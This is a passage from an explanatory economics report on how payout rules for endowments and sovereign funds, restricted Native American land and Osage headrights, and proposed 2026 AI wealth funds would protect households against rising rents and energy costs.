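Dybvig and Qin also found that smoothing can exhaust a fund. Under the mixture, payments fall by at most about a fifth a year, however fast the fund shrinks. If prices are stable and the fund loses 30 per cent on its investments three years in a row, the yearly payment rises from 4 per cent of the fund to 10 per cent, because the fund shrinks much faster than the payment. Spending at that rate makes recovery harder, and the fund would run out if the losses continued long enough. If the fund paid out a fixed percentage instead, it would become very small but would never run out.

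Three such years in a row are unlikely, but a smoothed rule can also harm a fund in milder markets. The fund spends its largest share just after prices have fallen, so it has less invested if they recover. *Institutional spending policies* (2018) finds that this link between returns and the spending rate affects a fund's later value, so two funds with the same average spending rate can end up with different amounts.

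Dybvig proposes a rule under which payments never fall. The fund puts enough in safe, inflation-protected bonds to cover the current payment forever and invests the rest in shares. Payments rise only when the shares do well enough to pay for more bonds. In his example the bonds earn 3 per cent after inflation, and the fund spends at least 1.5 per cent of its value.

With $600,000 per recipient, the payment would start at $9,000 a year, or $750 a month. Guaranteeing it takes $300,000 in bonds, which leaves $300,000 for shares. If the shares double, the fund is worth $900,000 and the payment rises permanently to $1,125 a month. If they become worthless, the tenant still gets $750. Guaranteeing $2,000 a month this way would take $800,000 in bonds, more than the whole fund. A secure payment from the same fund would therefore start at well under half of the insecure one.

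Mork and colleagues look for something less strict. They assume that people have a level in mind that a fund should provide, that this level rises over time, and that falling below it is painful but bearable. With their figures, the best simple policy is to spend 2.1 per cent of the fund a year and hold only 29 per cent of it in shares, which would start the tenant at $1,050 a month. By their measure, spending 3.3 per cent with the same investments is as bad as losing a fifth of the fund at the outset. They also recommend that, when the fund falls while payments are comfortably above the expected level, payments be cut by a larger percentage than the fund has lost. This is the reverse of smoothing and would be hard to defend to recipients who have just seen the market fall.

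These percentages depend on assumptions about how much people dislike risk, and the model leaves out any other income. In all of these analyses, however, a fund that promises a reliable income should spend less than it expects to earn.

### Owning what people have to buy

The rules described so far take the fund's investments as given and adjust at most for general inflation, which helps little in a relative price shock. Merton (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds*, argues that a fund should choose investments that offset such price changes.

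Merton starts with what a university needs money for. If teaching costs jump, an endowment with average growth pays for fewer teachers. Salaries are probably the largest cost, and universities in places with expensive housing must pay more to attract the same people. A university could therefore own homes nearby, which gain value when its salary costs rise. One that heats large laboratories could invest in oil. An adviser who looked only at risk and return would probably not recommend either investment.

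He also counts income from outside the endowment. Suppose a university has a $400 million endowment and expects future gifts worth $200 million today. Donors give more when share prices are high, so the gifts carry the same risk as $100 million in shares and $100 million in cash. To keep 60 per cent of its $600 million total in shares, the university needs $360 million in shares. The gifts count as $100 million of that, so the endowment should hold the other $260 million.

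The two considerations can conflict. Merton imagines a biology institute that already depends on the biotechnology industry for gifts and grants, which is a reason not to own biotech shares. But when the industry booms, companies hire away the institute's scientists and salaries rise, which is a reason to own some. A government that taxes AI companies would face the same choice. It would already have a stake in their profits, but their shares might still be useful if an AI boom raised people's rents.

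A fund that owns rented homes in the city and power stations would hedge the tenant's costs, since rent and electricity take 45 per cent of her $2,000 a month. Suppose her fund holds $270,000 of its $600,000 in these assets and pays out 4 per cent of its value a year. If rents, electricity prices and the value of these assets all rise by half, the fund grows to $735,000, and her monthly payment and her costs both rise to $2,450. If the fund had only 5 per cent of its money in these assets, her payment would rise to only $2,050.

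A smoothed payout would weaken the hedge. Suppose the general price index rises by 10 per cent in the same year. Under the mixture, four-fifths of her payment follows the index and a fifth follows the fund, so she gets $2,250 and is $200 short. The full gain reaches her over several years, as the loss did in the earlier example.

The match also depends on asset values rising as much as rents and energy prices, which happens only if investors expect the increase to last. Suppose a power station earns $5 million a year and is worth $100 million. If everyone expects its profits to double for two years, its value rises by only about $10 million. A fund that paid out a share of its value would pass on little of the extra profit, while one that paid out the station's profits as they came in would pass on much more. For a temporary shortage, the income from an asset is therefore a better basis for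 payments than its price.

A fund also cannot profit from a rise that everyone already expects. If investors believe that AI will make city land scarce, the current price of land reflects that belief, and a fund that buys now pays for the future increase in advance. Merton's argument concerns unexpected changes in costs. A government that already owns land, or gets it cheaply, is better off than one that has to buy it after the boom has begun.

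A fund that hedges by concentrating in homes and power stations is riskier than a diversified one with the same expected return, and it shrinks when rents fall. If rents and electricity prices halved, the tenant's payment would drop to $1,550, which would still cover her costs. But a homeowner on the same payment would lose $450 a month and save only $50 on electricity. A national fund has to choose one set of investments for both of them.

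Merton concedes that it is often hard to find investments that closely follow the price of a particular good. Shares in a company that owns flats across the country track rents in one town poorly, and an energy company's shares also depend on its debts and management. If the correlation between an asset and a cost is 0.5, where 1 means they move together perfectly, even the best hedge using that asset leaves 87 per cent of the uncertainty about the cost. Correlations measured in calm years may not hold in a crisis. For example, a price cap can limit a power station's profits while households pay more for the grid.

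Some needs have no obvious matching asset. Someone who needs daily personal care has to pay a carer's wages, and nobody can buy shares in wages. Merton expected banks to fill such gaps with custom-made contracts. He also considered having universities own the things they use, such as dormitories and laboratories. The value of these assets follows the university's costs closely, but they are hard to sell if its needs change. A fund that bought flats for its recipients would have the same problem if they wanted to move.

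### What universities did after losses

Merton's argument implies that an endowment should help most when other income falls, while Tobin's implies that payments should barely react to a single year's returns. Brown and colleagues tested both ideas on about 200 American doctoral universities, using data from 1986 to 2009. The period includes both the technology crash of 2001–2002 and the financial crisis, when the average endowment lost 19.7 per cent in one academic year.

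A rule based on past values should not respond to this year's return. Universities mostly followed their rules after gains, but when an endowment lost 10 per cent, they cut payments by 8.1 per cent in the same year. Comparing each university with others of its type, public or private, in the same state and year gives a similar result. A 10 per cent gain raised payments by about 3 per cent, while a 10 per cent loss cut them by 10.8 per cent. Brown and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that universities drew more from their endowments when government funding fell.

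Brown and colleagues explain this as "endowment hoarding", in which leaders value the size of the fund for its own sake. The pattern came entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10 per cent of its value when the current president took office. Presidents have a lot of influence over payouts, and those at these universities risk leaving a smaller endowment than they inherited. Legal limits on spending could also explain cuts, but Brown and colleagues tested for these and found that they did not explain the result. Ordinary caution is another possible reason, but it would not obviously depend on when the president started.

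The cuts led to job losses or unfilled posts. A loss equal to 10 per cent of a university's yearly budget reduced the number of tenured and tenure-track academics by 2.9 per cent that year and by another 6.1 per cent the next. Universities cut secretaries and maintenance workers to a similar extent, but the number of administrators did not change.

A fund that paid people an income could fail them in the same way. Even with a stated payout rule, its managers would be tempted to cut payments in a crash if their reputations depended on the fund's size. Many recipients would be losing work at the same time. A university can leave posts unfilled for a while, but a household with no other income has to cut its consumption immediately.

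### Norway's spending guideline

Norway saves its oil revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests abroad. In 2001 parliament adopted a guideline that the government should spend, over time, no more than the fund's expected real return, which it estimated at 4 per cent a year. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, the rate has been 3 per cent since 2018, and the fund was then paying for about 15 per cent of government spending. If governments followed the guideline strictly, a 20 per cent fall in the fund's value would cut the budget by about 3 per cent.

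Norway's government doesn't have to follow the spending guideline strictly. It can spread out large changes, and the guideline applies to the deficit it would have in a normal economic year. In a recession, when tax revenue falls, the fund can cover the difference without breaking the rule. Governments spent above the guideline during the pandemic in 2020 and below it in 2022. Mork and colleagues put the fund's contribution to the 2022 budget at about $30 billion, or 2.3 per cent of its value of about $1.3 trillion.

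The law also bars the government from borrowing to pay for its general spending while there is money left in the fund. Without this ban, the government could get around the guideline by leaving the fund untouched and running up debt, which would make the country poorer by the same amount.

By the arithmetic above, spending 3 per cent is still too much if that is the expected return. With a volatility of 12 per cent, for example, the fund could sustain only about 2.3 per cent. Mork and colleagues and *The Optimal Spending Rate versus the Expected Real Return* both criticise the guideline for this reason. Their models assume that no new money comes in, but Norway still adds oil and gas revenue to its fund. The spending rate will matter more once that revenue ends.

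Norway has had an easier task than a fund that pays households. Its money goes into the general budget, where ministers can make up for a bad year by delaying a road or raising a tax, and no Norwegian is personally owed a fixed sum. Guaranteeing even the 2022 payout of $30 billion every year forever, as Dybvig suggests, would have required keeping $1.2 trillion, nearly the whole fund, in safe bonds instead of stocks, if the bonds earned 2.5 per cent after inflation.

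### Taxing large endowments

A fund that keeps its capital intact also attracts political criticism and taxes. Senator Charles Grassley spent years accusing American universities of hoarding assets before Congress first taxed the largest private endowments in 2017, at 1.4 per cent of their investment income. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax sharply for tax years beginning after 2025. The rate now depends on endowment size per student, and universities with fewer than 3,000 fee-paying students are exempt.

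| Endowment per student | Tax on investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| More than $750,000, up to $2 million | 4% |
| More than $2 million | 8% |

Suppose a university has $2.5 million per student and earns 8 per cent, or $200,000, all of it taxable. It now owes $16,000 per student a year, up from $2,800. The new tax equals 0.64 per cent of the endowment each year. If the university can safely spend 3.9 per cent without the tax, it can spend only about 3.3 per cent with it, a cut of about a sixth. The top rate applies to all of a university's investment income, so the tax bill doubles when the endowment grows from just below $2 million per student to just above it.

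Endowment trustees can follow every rule in this section and still lose money to a tax, because payout rules bind only the people who run the fund. A national fund would not face a tax from its own government in the same sense, but a legislature could take its money more directly, as Alaska's has. Low payouts increase this risk. A fund that pays out 2 or 3 per cent a year is more likely to survive bad markets, but it also grows large in good ones, and voters with urgent needs will ask why so much money is not being spent.

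## Land and mineral rights that could not be sold

A government could let people hold scarce resources directly and forbid them to sell, as Korinek and Stiglitz propose, instead of paying them from a fund. The United States has placed such restrictions on Native American property since the nineteenth century. The restrictions did not stop the government from taking land, and officials could lift them. The Osage of Oklahoma kept their oil, but guardians and merchants took much of the income, and some white neighbours and in-laws murdered Osage people to inherit it. Where the restrictions lasted, many families ended up with land they could not borrow against and shared with hundreds of other heirs.

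### How tribes lost 90 million acres

Tribes held most reservation land in common in 1887, when the Dawes Act let the president divide reservations into individual plots called allotments. Heads of household received 160 acres, and single adults and orphans received 80. President Theodore Roosevelt later called the law "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass". Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, trace it to an alliance between reformers, who thought private property would make Native people live like white farmers, and speculators and local politicians, who wanted the land for settlers.

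The reformers expected speculators to press the new owners to sell. Section 5 of the act, as the U.S. Congress wrote it, therefore required the government to hold each allotment in trust for 25 years and voided any agreement to sell it during that time. After 25 years, the holder or the holder's heirs would receive full title (fee simple) and could sell to anyone.

By 1934 Native landholdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, tribes lost about 60 million acres by ceding land or through government purchases of "surplus" land, and 27 million through later laws that weakened the trust. Surplus land was what remained after agents gave out the allotments, and it often included the best farmland. The government resold it to settlers and companies, and Congress decided how to spend the tribes' money on their "education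 and civilization".

The timing confirms that individual owners did not cause most of the loss. Butler and Gutmann record 136.4 million acres in 1887 and 104.3 million in 1890 in *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs*. The act's 25-year trusts could not have ended before 1912, so tribes lost the first 32 million acres while allottees still had no right to sell. A ban on individual sales could not protect land that the government took from the tribe as a whole.

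Congress then opened several ways for the allotments themselves to leave the trust early.

| Year of law | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| 1902 | Heirs could sell an inherited allotment with official approval |
| 1906 (Burke Act) | The Secretary of the Interior could end a trust by declaring the holder competent |
| 1907 | Holders whom officials considered "non-competent" could sell on terms the Secretary set |
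| 1908 | The Secretary could sell a dead holder's allotment after judging the heirs incompetent |

An official could put land on the market by finding its owner competent or by finding the heirs incompetent. Under the Burke Act, the Secretary could end the trust without the owner's consent and without telling the owner. The land then became taxable, and many people lost their allotments at auction because they owed taxes on land they thought was still in trust.

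Other owners chose to sell, often because they had no other way to support themselves. The government had given them neither farming equipment nor training, and much of the land was too poor to farm. This fits Korinek and Stiglitz's fear that people in need will sell an asset too cheaply. But the 27 million acres include land lost through willing sales, forced titles and tax auctions, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many owners would have sold if officials had not intervened.

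In 1934 the Indian Reorganization Act stopped allotment and kept the remaining allotments in trust indefinitely, although the trust restriction was designed to last 25 years.

### The Osage headrights

The Osage had bought their reservation in what is now Oklahoma, and the Dawes Act exempted it. When Congress divided the land among them in 1906, each member received a share of the surface, but tribal leaders, notably James Bigheart, secured an unusual condition that the tribe keep everything underground in common. The income from oil and gas went in equal shares, called headrights, to the 2,229 people on the tribal roll.

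Owners could eventually sell their surface land, but not their headrights. In *DeNoya v. Arrington* (1932), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma found no law that let holders "of Indian blood" sell or pledge a headright. It also ruled that a dead member's creditors could not take income that arrived after the death.

Oil companies paid the Osage tribe a royalty on what they produced and bid for drilling leases at public auctions. An auction in June 1921 raised $4.6 million, or about $2,000 per headright. The Chemawa American's *Facts About Oklahoma Indians* (1920) reported that each Osage had received more than $7,000 in the past year and that the royalty had risen from a tenth of the oil to a sixth. According to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society, by 1926 a family of five was receiving more than $65,000 a year, which is well over $1 million at today's prices.

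As a claim on a scarce resource, the headright worked as its designers intended. It paid more as oil companies found more oil and competed for drilling rights, and no Osage family could lose it in a bad deal.

### Guardians, merchants and murderers

Many Osage never controlled this money. Only adults with a "certificate of competency" received their full share directly. For others, county courts could appoint guardians, usually local white lawyers or businessmen. According to Osage Culture, a site on the tribe's history, even children with living parents had to have guardians.

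A law the U.S. Congress passed in 1921 made it more valuable to be a guardian. An adult without a certificate received $1,000 a quarter, but if the adult had a guardian, the income went to the guardian instead. If a headright paid $10,000 in a year, an adult without a guardian got $4,000 and the government held the rest. A guardian received the whole $10,000 and decided how much to give the ward. Some guardians embezzled the money. Merchants charged Osage customers inflated prices and let them run up debts, which guardians could then pay with the wards' money.

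The ban on sale did not prevent any of this, because the thieves could take the income without owning the headright. Others who wanted to own a headright could not buy one from an Osage, but the law let non-Osage people inherit. Clary, a journalist at the news outlet ICT, writes that white families commonly married into Osage families in the early 1920s, some of them hoping to inherit.

Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman, lost most of her family. Gunmen shot her sister Anna Brown in 1921, and a bomb killed another sister, Rita Smith, in 1923. William Hale, a rancher who posed as a friend of the Osage, had organised the killings so that the family's headrights would pass to Mollie and then to her husband, Ernest Burkhart. Ernest was Hale's nephew and took part in the plot. Courts sentenced both men to life in prison.

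Most killers escaped punishment, partly because local officials helped hide the crimes. The Osage Nation gives estimates ranging from 25 victims into the hundreds, with few prosecutions. Its *Reign of Terror* describes how the coroner's office falsified death certificates, for example by recording poisonings as suicides. When Sybil Bolton died in 1925, aged 21, officials first blamed kidney disease and then suicide. Her grandson, the journalist Dennis McAuliffe, later concluded that she was murdered, and he suspects her guardian. All four of the guardian's other Osage wards had died by 1923.

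Racism and corrupt officials made these crimes possible, and the rules for headrights gave the killers a motive. Because headrights could not be sold, outsiders could acquire one mainly by inheriting it, and each was worth thousands of dollars a year. A right that ended when its holder died, like Alaska's state dividend, would have left a murderer nothing to inherit, but it would not have stopped a guardian from stealing the income while the ward lived.

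### What changed in 1925

Congress responded with *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925). Anyone convicted of killing an Osage, or of arranging the killing, could no longer inherit from the victim, but convictions were rare. The act also allowed only heirs "of Indian blood" to inherit headrights from members of half or more Osage descent, but it exempted people who were already married to an Osage. A white husband who had already married for money could therefore still inherit if nobody proved that he had killed his wife.

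The act did more to address theft. Courts now needed the Secretary of the Interior's approval to appoint a guardian for most Osage, and both the court and a federal superintendent had to approve what guardians spent. Guardians had to return anything they had received above $4,000 a year for each adult and $2,000 for each child. Any new debt taken on by an Osage without a certificate was void unless the Secretary had approved it, which made it riskier for merchants to sell on credit at inflated prices.

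These rules moved control from local courts to Washington and gave the Osage little more of it. The Secretary could revoke the certificate of competency of an adult of more than half Indian descent who was "squandering" money, but no such rule applied to white Oklahomans.

The fixed allowance also worked better in the boom than in the slump that followed. According to a letter in the U.S. Congress's *Affairs of the Osage Indians of Oklahoma*, low oil prices and output had cut Osage income well below $1,000 a quarter by 1937. The law still required the government to pay that amount to any adult under its supervision who had enough savings, so people's reserves shrank. The fixed payouts in the previous section would drain a fund in the same way after a market fall.

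### Who receives the oil money now

The tribe still owns all the minerals under its reservation of about 1,475,000 acres, and an elected council manages them. Common ownership, established in 1906, has kept oil companies and land buyers from acquiring ownership of the minerals for 120 years. It was less effective at keeping headrights within the tribe, because non-Osage people could inherit them in some circumstances until 1978, when Congress limited such heirs to receiving the income for life. The ban on sale applied to Osage holders, so a non-Indian who inherited a headright could sell it.

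The Bureau of Indian Affairs (2024), the federal agency that administers tribal trusts, released a list that shows where some of the headrights went. The Roman Catholic Diocese of Tulsa held 1.5 headrights, the royalty company Sabine Royalty Trust held 2.3, and the Oklahoma Historical Society held 2.3 as a trustee. At the September 2026 rate, the diocese's share would earn $9,345 a quarter. Some outside holders want to give their headrights back, but Clary reports that a law in effect since 1984 makes this difficult.

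Headright payments respond quickly to energy prices. A full headright paid $3,740 in June 2026 and $6,230 in September, an increase of 67 per cent, according to the Osage Nation's *HPP History/Production Information*. Royalties depend on the selling price of the oil, which must be at least the highest price that a major local buyer offers. Higher oil prices therefore probably explain most of the increase. Alaska's dividend formula would have taken years to pass on the same rise.

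But the resource can run down. The oil fields produce far less than they did in 1926, so even four payments of $6,230 would buy only about a tenth of what a year's headright income bought then. A headright would have protected a household well against a brief rise in energy prices, but a household that relied on it for a century would have had a poor income.

The federal government, as trustee, also lost some of the tribe's oil money. In 1999 the Osage sued the United States for failing to collect all the royalties that companies owed and for investing the proceeds badly. A court awarded the tribe $330.7 million for losses going back to the 1970s, Courthouse News reported. In October 2011 the two sides settled for $380 million, which also ended the tribe's other claims. After legal fees, each headright received $155,136. Keeping the mineral rights from buyers had not protected the holders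 from decades of losses by their trustee, and they waited 12 years for a remedy.

### Cobell and plots with a thousand owners

Holders of ordinary allotments had similar complaints. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, and four others sued on behalf of about 500,000 Native Americans. They argued that the government had failed to collect and pay out what companies owed for oil, timber and grazing on trust land. The case settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and the settlement became final in 2012.

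Only $1.5 billion of the settlement went to the plaintiffs as direct payments. The other $1.9 billion was to address fractionation, a problem that the trust had made worse. When an allottee died without a will, the heirs usually received equal shares in the whole plot, and their heirs divided those shares again. The Department of the Interior's *Ten Years of Restoring Land and Building Trust* (2023) illustrates this with a family in which every owner has three heirs, so one owner in the first generation becomes 243 in the sixth. If such a plot earned $4,000 a year in rent, each of the 243 owners would get about $16. One real plot on the Crow Creek Reservation in South Dakota has nearly 1,150 owners.

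Land with so many owners is hard to use, because anyone who wants to build on it or lease it has to deal with all of them. About 64 per cent of the country's 100,978 fractionated plots earned their owners nothing in fiscal year 2022. Keeping track of the shares contributes to government costs of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Fractionation can occur without a formal ban on sales. Families held half of all Black-owned land in the rural South as shared inheritances of this kind, according to a 1980 estimate cited in a VoxEU summary of research by Dippel and colleagues. But a ban makes the problem harder to fix, because one heir cannot simply buy out the others or sell the plot and divide the money.

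In 1983 Congress tried to reduce fractionation by law. When an owner died, any share of 2 per cent or less that had earned under $100 in the past year would pass to the tribe without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this down in *Hodel v. Irving* in 1987. It accepted that fractionation was a serious public problem, but held that the government could not abolish owners' right to leave property to their families without compensating the owners. The smallest share in the case, 1/3,645 of a 320-acre plot, was worth $12.30. In 1997 the court also struck down an amended version of the law.

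The Cobell settlement paid for voluntary purchases instead. Over ten years the government offered owners $4.3 billion for their shares, and owners accepted offers worth $1.69 billion. The government bought almost 1.1 million shares, equivalent to about 3 million acres, and placed them in trust for the tribes. Yet the number of shares available to buy fell only from 2.9 million to 2.4 million, apparently because inheritance created about half a million new ones. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024) cites a forecast that fractionation will return to its old level by 2038. LaCounte (2024), the director of the Bureau of Indian Affairs, repeated an earlier estimate that a full solution would cost $6 billion to $8 billion.

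### What the ban costs landowners

Restrictions on selling land can also make it harder for owners to borrow. A bank can't take restricted land if the borrower doesn't repay, so it may refuse a loan for a house or an irrigation system, or charge more for it.

Dippel and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of scarce credit and divided ownership. The 1934 law had left restricted plots next to plots with full title, and satellite images show how people have used each plot since 1974. Officials may have given full title to the best land or the best farmers, so a simple comparison could mislead. To limit differences in the land, they compared plots within squares two miles wide. They also used the original owners' birth years. Young children received their allotments later than their parents and older siblings, so fewer of their plots had left the trust when Congress ended the process.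 A child's year of birth should not otherwise affect how people use the plot a century later.

The plots with full title were 13 per cent more likely to have buildings or other development and had 35 per cent more land under cultivation, according to the paper's later abstract. In a 2020 version, Dippel and colleagues roughly estimated that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 to the value of a 160-acre plot. The range is wide because they had to infer land values from private plots near the reservations.

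In 1974, 40 years after the restriction became permanent, restricted plots were no less developed than their neighbours. The whole gap in development has arisen since then, as reservation economies moved from farming to tourism, services and manufacturing. A ban on sales can therefore appear to do little harm for a generation or two, then hold back development when the best use of the land changes. An AI boom might make land scarce at the same time.

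These results are strong evidence about how productively people use the land, but they don't show who benefits. Full title let families sell, and many plots now belong to people outside the tribe. A well-developed farm on a former allotment doesn't benefit the descendants of someone who lost the land at a tax auction in 1915. Families that kept restricted land still own it, though it is worth less.

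Land that belongs to a tribe as a whole was about as little used overall as the restricted individual plots, but since 1974 development on it has grown as fast as on land with full title. Tribes often cannot sell their land either, so the ban on sales alone is unlikely to explain why the individual plots fell behind. Having a single owner that can make decisions probably matters a lot. Dippel and colleagues conclude that either full title or a return to tribal ownership would be better than the present trust, and that each tribe should choose between them.

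### Shares in Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by transferring more than 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations and making Alaska Natives their shareholders. The shareholders had full voting rights and no federal trustee, but they could not sell their shares for 20 years. These corporations are separate from the state's oil dividend.

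As 1991 approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy control of the corporations and, with it, the land. Congress passed an extension in December 1987. Dolan (1988) reported that congressional officials held the bill back from the White House because they feared that President Ronald Reagan would let it lapse unsigned. The bill became law in February 1988.

The restriction would have expired in 1991 under the old law, but under the new one it continues until a corporation's shareholders vote to end it. PolicyRisk's *Duration of alienability restrictions* notes that a board can start such a vote only once every five years, which makes it harder for a would-be buyer to keep pressing for one. *ANCSA at 35* (2007), a legal history of the settlement, compares the effect to that of the 1934 law, which also kept property in Native hands as a deadline approached, though the new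 law does so without federal trusteeship.

Under the Burke Act, officials could end a family's protection without telling them, whereas in Alaska the owners decide together by vote. A shareholder who needed money and had counted on selling in 1991 could not do so unless the others agreed. The restriction covers only the shares, so a corporation's managers can still make bad investments or sell some of its assets. Shareholders have to restrain them by voting, as in any company.

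The U.S. Congress also let shareholders decide whether to issue shares to Alaska Natives born after 1971, who could otherwise get them only by inheritance or gift. If a corporation with 1,000 equal shareholders admits 500 young people on the same terms, each existing shareholder's part of any dividend falls by a third. Existing shareholders therefore have to vote to reduce their own income. The Osage roll of 2,229 has no similar procedure for adding people, and a descendant whose family's headright has passed to someone else receives nothing from the oil.

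## AI wealth funds and compute allowances proposed so far

In 2026 a US senator, the president and the heads of several AI companies suggested giving the public a share of the income from AI. Under most of these proposals, payments would depend on the profits or share prices of AI companies, which may not rise when rents or electricity prices do. Revenue from taxes on land and energy producers' profits would track those costs more closely, but economists have shown more interest in these taxes than politicians have.

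### Sanders's 50 per cent stake

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax large AI companies in shares instead of money. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would own half the company. The company would receive nothing in return, so each existing share would lose about half its value.

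Under the U.S. Senate's text of the bill, the tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment in them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part, and only that part would pay the tax.

The Treasury would also get half of any shares a company issued later. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises another $10 billion from investors. The Treasury's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the earlier private owners lose that $5 billion. This would make it expensive for AI companies to raise money by selling shares, and many of them need to raise a lot.

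Senator Sanders has introduced a bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund, which his office expects to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, or $350 billion. That would pay each of some 340 million Americans about $1,000 a year, which matches Sanders's own estimate. But payments of that size would leave none of the $350 billion for health care, education and housing, which the bill also lists as purposes.

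The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* describes the 5 per cent as a yearly dividend that the fund "would pay out". But the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate the money, so Congress would have to pass another law before anyone was paid. Alaska's dividend depends on a similar vote.

The fund might also lack the cash for payouts, because it may not make any that would require it to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. He acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported. Private owners would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to collect $350 billion. If they paid 1 per cent of their value in dividends, the fund would get $70 billion, or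 about $200 a person.

Fortune (2026) asked what would happen if the companies' share prices fell. Sanders's office responds to such doubts by saying that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but payments would be based on the fund's average value over 12 months. If share prices halved and stayed there, the sum available to recipients would halve within about a year.

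This payout rule doesn't account for the cost of living, and expensive electricity could reduce AI companies' profits and therefore the payments. The fund would own some things that gain from a shortage, such as data centres with long-term contracts for cheap power. Even so, $1,000 a year is small next to a serious rise in housing costs, and would cover the tenant's $800-a-month shortfall for about five weeks.

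Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Proposals from AI companies and the White House

OpenAI proposed a much less specific fund in April 2026. Its paper, quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, calls for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. Bao's *美国版“AI全民红利”*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI has suggested several AI companies could donate shares to start the fund and has asked governments and the industry to work out the plan together. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses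 and was choosing researchers to fund.

*MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump said in June that the public could become a partner in AI companies, and that this "would be a beautiful thing". In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about a donation of OpenAI shares. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent of its shares instead of 50, the fund would be worth $700 billion. Spending 5 per cent of the fund each year would give each American about $100 annually.

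Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers to start with help for workers and add permanent income support only if AI greatly reduces demand for labour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes. He also mentions universal capital accounts, in which each person would hold their own investments.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's proposals, ties them to the level of unemployment.

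| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Let more people have capital accounts, and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds; insure workers against falls in pay |
| About 10% | Expand unemployment insurance; add support for particular industries and relief for basic needs |
| Unprecedented | Possibly a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or other ways of sharing ownership |

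Anthropic says it is less certain about the last row. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, since people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse. But an AI boom could double rents in a city where nearly everyone has work, and the unemployment rate would not reflect it. A government that adopted this plan would need a separate trigger based on the cost of necessities.

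Amodei writes that AI companies "should pay to absorb rate increases" for electricity, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. A company can pay for a new power line to its own data centre, but it is harder to compensate every household whose bill rises because of a regional capacity auction, which was the main problem in PJM.

Elon Musk has called for federal cheques that would give everyone a "universal HIGH INCOME". According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he argues that robots will produce so much that the cheques won't cause inflation. Even if the cheques don't raise average prices, they could raise city rents as people spend part of the money bidding for the same homes.

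Bao reports that South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested a "citizens' dividend" from the excess profits of AI after the market values of the memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix had climbed to about a trillion dollars. Because a chip shortage raises both laptop prices and the profits that would fund the dividend, the payments would partly protect South Koreans against higher computer prices, though not against higher rents.

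### Who controls the money

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such schemes by how much control they give recipients over the machines, companies and other capital that produce the income.

| Scheme | What recipients control |
|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts from the rich | Nothing |
| Basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that also owns shares |
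| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with voting rights |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Particular machines or buildings that they can shut down |

Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but include them to show the strongest form of control. They also note that the order is not strict, since a public fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders would have.

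Owning shares has an advantage over taxing companies because shareholders still receive their dividends if a company moves abroad, while its home government may lose the tax.

The main reason to want more control is the fear that a state will stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho argue that, historically, industrial employers needed healthy, literate workers, who lived close together in cities and could organise strikes, and that this gave elites a reason to accept democracy and the welfare state. If robots did all the work, a strike would threaten nobody, and support for the poor might eventually disappear. A kill switch would restore some of that power by letting people stop machines, much as workers now stop their own labour.

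Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the old and the disabled. They compare the arrangement to paying taxes. An arrangement like this can last indefinitely because if one rich person cheats, the others' taxes pay for the courts that punish the cheat, and each of them pays partly to avoid the same punishment.

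Pensions are limited evidence, though, because most pensioners once worked and paid contributions, and most workers expect to become pensioners. A permanent basic income would lack that exchange between generations, but its recipients would be a majority of voters. Alaska's experience suggests that such a majority can prevent a payment from being abolished without preventing cuts to it.

Even if people need capital for their security, the state could pay them cash and let them buy it themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital directly:

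- People used to earning wages may save too little or invest badly.
- Spreading ownership may protect everyone from a few very rich people with too much political power.
- A large fund can invest more cheaply and buy stakes in private companies that small investors can't reach.

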